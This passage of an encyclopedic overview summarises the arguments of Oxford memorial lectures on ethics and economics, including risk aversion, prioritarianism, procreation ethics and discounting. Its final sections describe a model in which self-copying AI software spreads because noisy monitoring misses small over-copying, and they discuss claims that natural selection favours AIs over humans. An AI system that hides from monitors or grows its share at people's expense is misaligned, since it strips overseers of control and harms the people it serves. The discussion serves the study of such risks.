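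Risk aversion also gives donors a reason to split their money. Suppose every $100 given to either of two charities does 1 or 2 units of good with equal probability, and the two charities' results are independent. Giving $200 to one charity and giving $100 to each both have an expected value of 3. With squared weights, the single gift is worth 2.5 and the split gift 2.625, because splitting makes a middling result more likely. But if other donors already favour one charity heavily, a risk-averse person who cares about the overall result should give everything to the other.

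In the lecture, Buchak argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should be as risk-averse as is reasonable. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and we can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Ice does nothing for a spasm and gives mild relief for a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Buchak thought we may choose heat for ourselves but ought to use ice on him. If heat makes the injury worse, he can complain that we took a risk he hadn't agreed to, but he has no similar complaint if we were too careful. Buchak applied the same default to future people, since they can't tell us their attitudes either. For ambiguity, Buchak found no such asymmetry and tentatively recommended being neutral.

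Buchak concluded that, for equal expected value, existential insurance is better than health programmes, which are better than lottery tickets. A health programme can still be the best choice if its expected value is high enough. Buchak was more guarded in the article, which left open whose attitudes to risk should count and said only that there may be a good case for caution when we choose for others. In the abstract of a talk for July 2026, Buchak (2026) offered a general principle for such choices, based on a parallel with sharing benefits and burdens between people.

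Snowden (2019) objected to using Buchak's theory in this way. *Should we give to more than one charity?* argues that choosing for others differs from choosing for ourselves, and that when other people's welfare is at stake we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. The shoulder example does not fully answer this objection, because it concerns one person whom our choice could harm. A cautious donor may help fewer people on average to get a more predictable total, and the people who miss out also have a complaint.

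Katie Steele also doubted that risk aversion is a moral reason. According to the PhilEvents abstract for *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation* (2023), Steele considered several meanings of "caution". If it only means valuing consequences correctly, it is a reason, but a trivial one. If it means risk aversion in the ordinary sense, Steele did not find it convincing. Steele's alternative starts from a benchmark that we ought to aspire to, which changes how much expected gains and losses count relative to each other. For example, a government that aims to keep everyone out of poverty might give more weight to falling short of that aim than to exceeding it. This version of caution requires a benchmark that is right for the decision, so its defenders need to explain how to find it.

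### Equality between people and generations

Stefánsson's lecture was about two theories that give extra weight to people who are badly off. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians hold that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others. Both theories attract people who object that utilitarians add up welfare and ignore its distribution. Stefánsson argued that neither theory lets us take a moderate view of both small and large inequalities.

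Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, give the example of Ann and Bob, who could each have 50 units of welfare. A unit might be a year of very happy life. Alternatively, Ann could have 49.1 units and Bob 51. This raises total welfare by only a tenth of a unit, so it seems reasonable to prefer equality. A prioritarian with this preference at every level of welfare always rejects a loss of 0.9 units for one person in return for a gain of 1 for another. The prioritarian then also has to reject a loss of 8 units for one person in return for a gain of any size for another.

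This follows from a short calculation. Suppose the last unit of welfare a person has is worth 1, morally speaking. The preference implies that the next unit is worth less than 0.9, the one after it less than 0.81, and so on, so the total value of any further gains stays below 9. Each further unit the person loses is worth at least 1/0.9 times as much as the one before. The loss of eight units is therefore at least as bad as 1 + 1.11 + 1.23 + …, or about 11.9, and even an infinite gain cannot make up for it. The result is the same if half of a large population loses eight units each and the other half gains.

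In the lecture *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefánsson (2021) began with a case in which one generation can give up a little under a tenth of its welfare to make a later generation of the same size enormously better off. Most people would think it better if the first generation did so, as long as it was fairly well off. Stefánsson used a version of prioritarianism named after Tony Atkinson, the economist whom GPI's other lecture series honours. If welfare is proportional to income, someone who holds that theory and approves of the first generation's sacrifice can't also say that two incomes of £20,000 are better than one of £20,200 and one of £19,820, even though the unequal incomes total only £20 more.

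Egalitarians who weight people's welfare by their rank have a similar problem. The gains they have to refuse are finite, but in one of Stefánsson's examples they must refuse a gain of almost 7 × 10^449 for everyone in a population of a billion.

Stefánsson saw three possible responses: giving the worse off almost no priority when little is at stake, accepting extreme priority when a lot is at stake, or rejecting both theories. He expected few effective altruists to accept extreme priority, since many of them want future people to have extremely good lives. He also mentioned that egalitarians might reply by judging inequality within a society by one standard and inequality between societies or generations by another. Prioritarians can't easily make this reply, because they think only a person's own level of welfare matters.

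Another possible reply is to prefer equality in small cases only when people are badly off. The value of further units then doesn't have to keep shrinking at higher levels, so the infinite result no longer follows. But Nebel and Stefánsson later relax the assumption that the preference holds at every level, so this reply may only make the dilemma milder.

Utilitarians face a version of this problem too. They often explain why unequal wealth is bad by saying that an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one. If that is why £100,000 each is better than £101,000 for Ann and £99,500 for Bob, then the same explanation implies that £75,000 each is better than £17 trillion for Ann and £67,000 for Bob. Stefánsson thought the equal outcome might well be better in the second case, but for a different reason, which was that someone so rich would have dangerous power over everyone else.

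Jeffrey Sanford Russell's lecture was about the principle that benefits to future generations count for roughly as much as benefits to people alive today. According to the abstract of the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022), most philosophers accept this principle and it is an important part of the case for longtermism, but it has paradoxical consequences for reasoning about value and risk in the very long run. A well-known paradox of this kind, though not necessarily one Russell discussed, involves an endless series of generations. In one future, every second generation is well off. In another, those generations are still well off, but so are half of the others. The second future seems better, since it is better for some generations and worse for none. Yet both contain infinitely many good and infinitely many bad generations, so we could turn one into the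 other by reordering the generations. If order makes no difference, the two futures are equally good. To avoid this conflict, people who count all generations equally can say that order makes no difference only when finitely many generations are rearranged, but then they need a reason for the limit.

### Creating happy and miserable people

Theron Pummer lectured on the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose we can either carry on as usual or cut carbon emissions. Cutting them would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would give people two centuries from now much better lives. It would also change when people meet and have children, and these effects would spread until, after two centuries, none of the people alive would have existed otherwise. If we carry on as usual, the people of that time can't say that we made them worse off, because with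 lower emissions they would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to explain what we did wrong.

The problem is hardest for people who hold a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if some particular person has a complaint against it. One attraction of this view is that it implies the procreation asymmetry, which says that we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable but no duty to create people just because they would be happy. A miserable person has a complaint about being created, but if we don't create a happy person, there is nobody to have a complaint.

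Pummer's solution, in a working paper with the same title as the lecture, distinguishes two kinds of moral reason. A requiring reason can make it wrong not to do something. A permitting reason, which Pummer also calls a justifying reason, can make an act acceptable but never obligatory. Suppose you can stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by losing your legs. The stranger's life is a requiring reason to help, but the loss of your legs is a permitting reason strong enough that you may refuse. If helping would only muddy your shoes, you must help. In general, an act is wrong if the requiring reasons favour an alternative overall and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to make it acceptable.

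Pummer applied this to creating people. Any suffering in a future life is a requiring reason not to create that life, even if the life as a whole would be good. Happiness in that life is only a permitting reason to create it. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so without the permitting reason almost all parents would act wrongly.

Pummer's lecture handout contains a series of choices between creating Amy, creating a different person called Bobby, and creating nobody. These are three of them, with the verdicts that Pummer's principles imply:

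| Amy's life | Bobby's life | Is it wrong to create Amy instead of Bobby? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 years of happiness, no suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | No |
| 40 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | No |

We can have a duty to cut emissions if doing so means less suffering in future lives, even if the cuts change who will exist and everyone would have a life worth living either way. But according to the abstract on PhilEvents, we are "never morally required" to improve future lives if this merely adds happiness. This limit applies to choices between creating different people. If Amy will exist either way, there is a requiring reason to give her 60 happy years rather than 40, because she could complain about the shorter life.

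Pummer criticised total utilitarianism for implying that people alive today must make enormous sacrifices so that there will be 10⁴⁰ happy people in the far future instead of 10²⁰. He accepted that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denied that it comes from the happiness of possible people. This would remove one of the main arguments for longtermism, that the future could contain a vast number of happy people. Work to reduce future suffering would still matter.

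The view fits well with earlier defences of the asymmetry. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* also interprets the asymmetry as a claim about requiring reasons, which leaves room for weaker reasons to create happy people. A case in Parfit's late paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* is more awkward for the view. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong because of the good lives that would never be lived has to reject Pummer's view, though Pummer could still object to the choice on other grounds.

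A case on Pummer's own handout is also difficult for Pummer's principles. If we invest in vaccines, future people will die at 60, and if we don't, the same number of different people will die at 40. It seems clear that we should invest, but on these principles we have a duty to do so only if dying at 40 brings extra suffering or is itself bad for the person, and not if it only means missing twenty more good years.

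Jacob Nebel, Stefánsson's co-author, gave the last lecture before GPI closed, on puzzles about the same asymmetry. The Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025) announced it with a provisional title and no abstract. One familiar puzzle in this area arises because nearly every child has some small chance of a miserable life. If a possible child's happiness counts for nothing, that chance seems enough to make having children wrong. If happiness can outweigh the chance of misery, it is hard to see why it gives us no reason to create happy people when there is no such risk. Pummer's permitting reasons are one attempt to explain this.

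In spring 2026, the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which now runs the series, reported that the lecture's recording had just over 700 views on YouTube.

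## The Atkinson Memorial Lectures and their arguments

In his work on inequality, Tony Atkinson devised a widely used way of weighing gains to the poor against gains to the rich. GPI and Oxford's Department of Economics ran the lecture series in his memory. The first lecture took place in February 2018, fifteen months before the first Parfit lecture.

| Date | Lecturer | Title | Paper or other record |
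|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2018 | Yew-Kwang Ng | Global extinction and animal welfare | *Global Policy*, 2019 |
| 11 June 2019 | Marc Fleurbaey | Valuing (far) future generations | Transcript |
| 17 June 2021 (online) | Charles Jones | The past and future of economic growth | *Annual Review of Economics*, 2022 |
| 13 June 2022 | Ingela Alger | Evolutionary foundations of morality and altruism | Transcript |
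| 9 June 2023 | Christian Gollier | The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties | Recording |
| 16 May 2024 | Daron Acemoglu | Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI | Recording |
| 18 June 2025 | Jeffrey Ely | Natural selection of artificial intelligence | Working paper with Balazs Szentes, 2024 |

The Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2021* announced that Jones, a GPI affiliate, would speak on semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, new ideas get harder to find, so living standards keep rising only if the number of researchers keeps rising too, which in the long run depends on population.

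### Extinction and animal suffering

Ng wanted effective altruists to concentrate on preventing human extinction and reducing animal suffering. He argued that the future is so valuable that even a small change in the probability of extinction matters, and that we could almost certainly spare animals a great deal of suffering while giving up little ourselves.

Ng (2018) separated two discount rates in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, the paper based on the lecture. Future income should be discounted by perhaps 3–5% a year, mainly because richer people gain less from an extra dollar. At 5%, an income of $10,000 a year that starts in 200 years and never stops is worth $11.56 today. Future welfare should be discounted only by the yearly chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it, which Ng put well below 0.1%. The lower rate applies to extinction because extinction destroys welfare.

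Ng added that a higher risk of extinction can be a reason to do more for the future. If a bushfire threatens your house, you have less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the ground outside. He thought we should therefore accept slower growth for the sake of the environment. With growth of 1.4% a year instead of 1.5%, people in 300 years would be about 65 times as rich as we are instead of 87 times, which is a small loss if slower growth makes them more likely to exist.

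The argument requires some estimate of how much environmental protection lowers the risk. Ng conceded that climate change was very unlikely to cause extinction soon, but held that even a probability of 0.005% would be unacceptable. His case therefore depends on tiny probabilities, which many people distrust.

Ng also discussed AI as a threat to survival and ranked it below climate change. He thought that the AI of 2018 was essentially no different from a pocket calculator. He also thought that machines might need feelings before they could have real goals, and that developing such feelings would take centuries if it was possible at all. He feared that regulating AI too early would delay large benefits, whereas climate policy has mostly good side effects. If machines did come to have feelings, and much better lives than ours, he thought it might even be progress for them to replace us.

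The point about feelings is weak, because a machine can do harm without wanting anything. Ng accepted this and compared such a machine to a guided missile, but he expected people to cope with accidents of that kind. The calculator comparison is also out of date. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes systems that already carry out complex software tasks with little supervision.

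Ng's examples about animals were more practical. Jockeys whip horses to get ahead of other jockeys, so the races would be just as good if nobody could use a whip. Fishmongers in Hong Kong cut live eels in half to show customers how fresh they are, and would sell about as many if all of them had to stop. Ng also argued that larger cages for chickens would not hurt farmers' profits in the long run. Competition already keeps those profits at a normal level, so consumers would pay for the larger cages, and many of them eat too much meat anyway.

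### What a distant benefit is worth today

Fleurbaey (2019) showed how much climate policy depends on the discount rate. He used a model by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus to test a drastic plan to end carbon emissions by 2030. Without discounting, the cost looks tiny beside the later benefits. At 1.5%, the rate Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate economics, the benefits are far smaller. They nearly vanish at Nordhaus's 4.5%, and at the 7% the American government then favoured, only the cost is visible.

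Fleurbaey did not think that the usual reasons for high rates worked. The chance that humanity will disappear justifies only a very low rate. Market interest rates reflect what people want for themselves, such as savings for old age, and may have little to do with what they owe to people centuries away. He preferred to start from a view about how much priority worse-off people should have, which leads to the Ramsey formula:

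discount rate = pure time preference + A × growth rate of consumption

Here A is Atkinson's measure of aversion to inequality. If A is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and we have no preference for the present as such, the discount rate is 4%. If consumption instead falls by 1% a year, the rate is −2%, and a pound for our poorer descendants counts for more than a pound for us. Heavy discounting is therefore reasonable only if people in the future are richer than we are, and many may still be poor even if average consumption grows. Fleurbaey's group at Princeton kept Nordhaus's discounting but assumed that climate damage would fall more heavily on the poor, and found that emissions should be cut about as urgently as Stern had recommended.

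Fleurbaey was less convinced that extinction deserves special attention. He argued that a catastrophe can affect only some of the people who ever live, and that today's poverty does the same, so we already live in a catastrophic world. Greaves objected from the audience that one of these groups might be far larger than the other. Fleurbaey agreed that the size of each group matters, which concedes much of the longtermist case.

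The rest of the lecture was about risk. The standard method makes a planner exactly as averse to risk as to inequality, although these are different attitudes. In work with Stéphane Zuber, Fleurbaey proposed treating them separately. For each possible future, we first find the equal income that would be as good as the unequal ones. With A = 2, for example, incomes of £10,000 and £40,000 are as good as £16,000 each. We then apply our attitude to risk to these equivalent incomes. A planner who minds risk more than inequality will let a few people bear a danger so that society as a whole is safe, while one who minds inequality more will want everyone to share the same outcome.

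Fleurbaey admitted that he wasn't sure the proposal worked, partly because it requires comparisons between people with different attitudes to risk. He was also sceptical of ambiguity aversion as a guide to policy, as Buchak had been in the first Parfit lecture a few weeks earlier. Policymakers who dislike unclear probabilities may avoid useful information because it could make the probabilities less clear.

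In *The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties*, Gollier (2023) took up a problem that the Ramsey formula leaves open, which is how to discount when nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. He wanted to value carbon emissions, ideally at the discounted damage that one more tonne does. That damage lasts for centuries, and the fate of civilisation, the severity of climate change and the pace of green technology are all deeply uncertain.

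Suppose that £1,000 is due in 200 years and that the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4%.

| Discount rate | Value today of £1,000 in 200 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | £137 |
| 4% | 39p |
| Average of the two values | £69 |
| 2.5%, the midpoint of the two rates | £7 |

The average of £69 corresponds to a single rate of about 1.35%. Averaging the values gives nearly ten times as much as averaging the rates, because the 4% case contributes almost nothing. The longer the delay, the closer the implied rate gets to 1%.

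Gollier does not accept this simple average as it stands. In earlier work he pointed out that we could equally well average what £1 invested today will be worth in 200 years, which is about £7 at 1% and £2,551 at 4%. That average implies a rate of about 3.6%, so the same uncertainty seems to justify either a low rate or a high one. In 2010 Gollier and Martin Weitzman, who had proposed the first kind of average, published a solution in which the two methods agree once the calculation allows for how much an extra pound is worth in each possible future. The right rate then declines over time towards its lowest possible value. Gollier therefore supports a lower rate for the far future than for the near future, though his abstract for the lecture contains no figure.

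### Why people are partly moral

Economists often assume that people are selfish, and so recommend taxes and payments to change behaviour. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism*, asked what motives we should expect people to have, given that our ancestors all managed to reproduce. In her models, people inherit preferences through genes or culture, and preferences that lead to more surviving children become more common. A preference is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread through a population that has it.

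Alger's first result, from work with Jörgen Weibull, was about altruism between siblings. Siblings share half their genes by descent, so standard biology predicts that each should give the other's reproductive success about half the weight of their own. But siblings who can expect help also change how hard they work. When Alger and Weibull included this in their model, the stable weight was still close to 0.5 in generous environments but only about 0.2 in the harshest, where harvests vary a lot and extra effort produces little. Alger suggested that this could help explain why individualism arose early in north-western Europe. That history is consistent with the model but doesn't test it, since the region was distinctive in many other ways.

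Her second result was that selection favours a partly Kantian concern, which makes people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. In Alger and Weibull's formula, a person who does x when the other does y values the result at

(1 − k) × own payoff from x against y + k × own payoff if both did x

where k is the strength of the moral concern. Suppose that two people get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. A selfish person cheats a cooperator, because 5 is more than 3. A partly moral person values cheating at 5 − 4k, and so cooperates if k is more than a half. The concern can spread because people tend to meet others who resemble them, so cooperators often benefit from one another's cooperation. How strong it should be depends on how often like meets like, which is hard to measure for our distant ancestors.

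### Acemoglu on human agency

The last two lectures were about AI, but this is very weak evidence of a trend in economics. GPI co-organised the series and had its own research agenda on AI, and Ely's lecture was originally going to be about something else. Early in its planning, the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* advertised it as "Incentive-compatible information design". Better evidence of interest in AI among economists is the handbook on the economics of transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research organisation, for which Hadfield and Koh wrote their chapter.

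Acemoglu (2024), in *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI*, argued that human agency, people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives, is a fundamental value. He saw it as threatened by the habit of judging people by a single kind of talent, the analytical skill that universities teach and reward, and by the use of digital technology to sideline people. He thought the ideas behind these two threats support each other and together have widened the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. One possible link is that a society that values people mainly for their analytical skill has little reason to keep them in charge once a machine has more of it.

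Acemoglu expected the next stage of AI to make this worse, because developers aim for general intelligence and too much automation. He had been making parts of the argument for years. In a 2020 speech, he traced cultural backlash to technological and economic trends. He published the speech after winning the Nobel Prize, under the title *Nobel Laureate Acemoglu on Automation, Inequality, and the Future of Society* (Acemoglu, 2024).

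Acemoglu makes the economic part of the case in his book with Simon Johnson. Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* summarises the book's target as the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology leads firms to hire more workers and so raises wages. If a factory replaces 90 of its 100 workers with machines and makes as much as before, output per worker is ten times higher, but the owner has no reason to hire more workers or raise the pay of the ten who remain. Acemoglu holds that workers gain only if technology makes them more useful and institutions give them a share of the proceeds. For example, an AI system that helps a nurse interpret symptoms could make her more useful, while one that tells her what to do would take the decision away from her.

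Some economists are more optimistic about wages. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) cites Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, who showed that new technology raises average wages under plausible assumptions, chiefly that machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. This is a serious objection to the idea that automation makes workers in general poorer, but a weaker objection to the lecture, because average wages can rise while people without degrees lose status and control over their work.

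Brunnermeier (2026) raises a related worry in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers. He argues that people can draw on knowledge they don't have because they trust experts and institutions, and that AI agents disrupt this arrangement. Acemoglu was concerned with who makes decisions, while Brunnermeier is concerned with whether people can still rely on someone who understands those decisions.

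### Ely on machines that make machines

Ely applied evolutionary stability, which Alger had used to study human motives, to software. He asked whether a competitive market would keep AI working for people if AI also produced more AI.

In Ely and Szentes's model, firms use machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. Machines wear out and must be replaced. People decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, but its software determines how its output is divided between the two kinds of goods. A machine with software of type h first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then makes consumer goods. The ideal type is h = 1, because each machine replaces itself exactly and leaves the rest of its output for people.

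Now suppose that an error in copying the software produces a machine with h = 1.1. If each machine makes three units of output, an ideal machine gives people two units and the faulty one gives them 1.9. But the faulty type grows by 10% in each generation, so after 50 generations there are 117 times as many of them, as long as firms treat them like the others. The result therefore depends on what buyers can see. Firms select software that copies itself when they choose which machines to buy and power, although nobody designed or wanted this.

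| What buyers know about the software | Possible equilibria | Which can last |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Efficient production | Efficient production, if prices penalise over-copying |
| Nothing | Efficient production, or machines only | Machines only |
| A noisy signal of how many copies it made | Efficient production, or machines only | Machines only |

With full knowledge, the market can set a price of zero for machines that copy themselves too much. Their owners then can't sell the copies, so they give these machines less electricity, and the type dies out. But transparency alone isn't enough, because if all machines have the same price, owners don't mind whether they sell machines or consumer goods, and the faulty type spreads anyway.

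With no knowledge, nothing stops the faulty type. In the only stable outcome, machines use all their output to replace themselves and people get nothing. This outcome is stable because each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy, so no other type can grow faster.

The third case is the most realistic and the most surprising. Buyers see the number of copies a machine made, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading up to 1 + a looks normal. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever a reading is too high, a faulty type still grows by a factor of at least

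h × G(1 + a − h)

in each generation, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no more than x. At h = 1 this equals one, and as h rises slightly above one, it increases. The advantage from making extra copies grows in proportion to their number, but the risk of detection at first grows much more slowly.

Suppose the signal's errors can be as large as 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers then have only a 1 in 800 chance of catching a machine that makes 1.005 copies, so it spreads. If the signal is ten times as accurate, the chance rises to 1 in 8, which is enough to eliminate that type. But buyers would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching a machine that makes 1.0001 copies, so that type still spreads. The same is true of some sufficiently small fault however accurate the signal is.

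The proof depends on very large errors being rare. If all errors within a narrow range were equally likely, buyers would catch small faults often enough to stop them. The model also leaves out government, which could ration electricity or require tests when individual firms have no reason to.

Economists objected to other assumptions when an early draft appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on an economics blog, welcomed a formal model of the danger but suggested three changes:

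- **Rising costs** could make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The model already has a fixed supply of electricity, though, so the harm comes from the share of output that machines take, not from unlimited numbers.
- **Better contracts** between people and machines could reward good behaviour. This would help with machines that respond to incentives, but those in the model just follow their programs. Contracts that make sellers liable for faults seem more promising.
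- **Competition between machines** could mean that a faulty type grows at the expense of other machines and not of people. Ely and Szentes's result may well depend on having only one kind of machine.

The philosophers Friederich and Boudry made a broader case against evolutionary pessimism in *The Selfish Machine*. They were replying to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks argued that AI could outcompete people. Friederich and Boudry think AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, since intelligent buyers choose docile and obedient systems even in a ruthless market. They agree that AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. The breeding comparison is a good answer to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Ely, whose buyers also want useful machines but fail because they can't see small differences, and breeders can't select for a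 trait they can't see.

Hadfield and Koh later took up a similar question, asking whether markets still serve people well when AI agents shop for them. Mistakes in these purchases needn't distort prices if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Ely's model gives a reason to doubt that mistakes cancel out where machines copy themselves, because the copying errors that survive are those that favour more copying.

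The model also doesn't specify how long selection takes. In the example above, the type that makes 1.0001 copies needs about 14,000 generations to double its share. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds in a different model that selection may take many human generations when the fastest-growing type starts rare or has only a small advantage. That leaves time to notice and respond, but it also means that AI that behaves well at first may not continue to.
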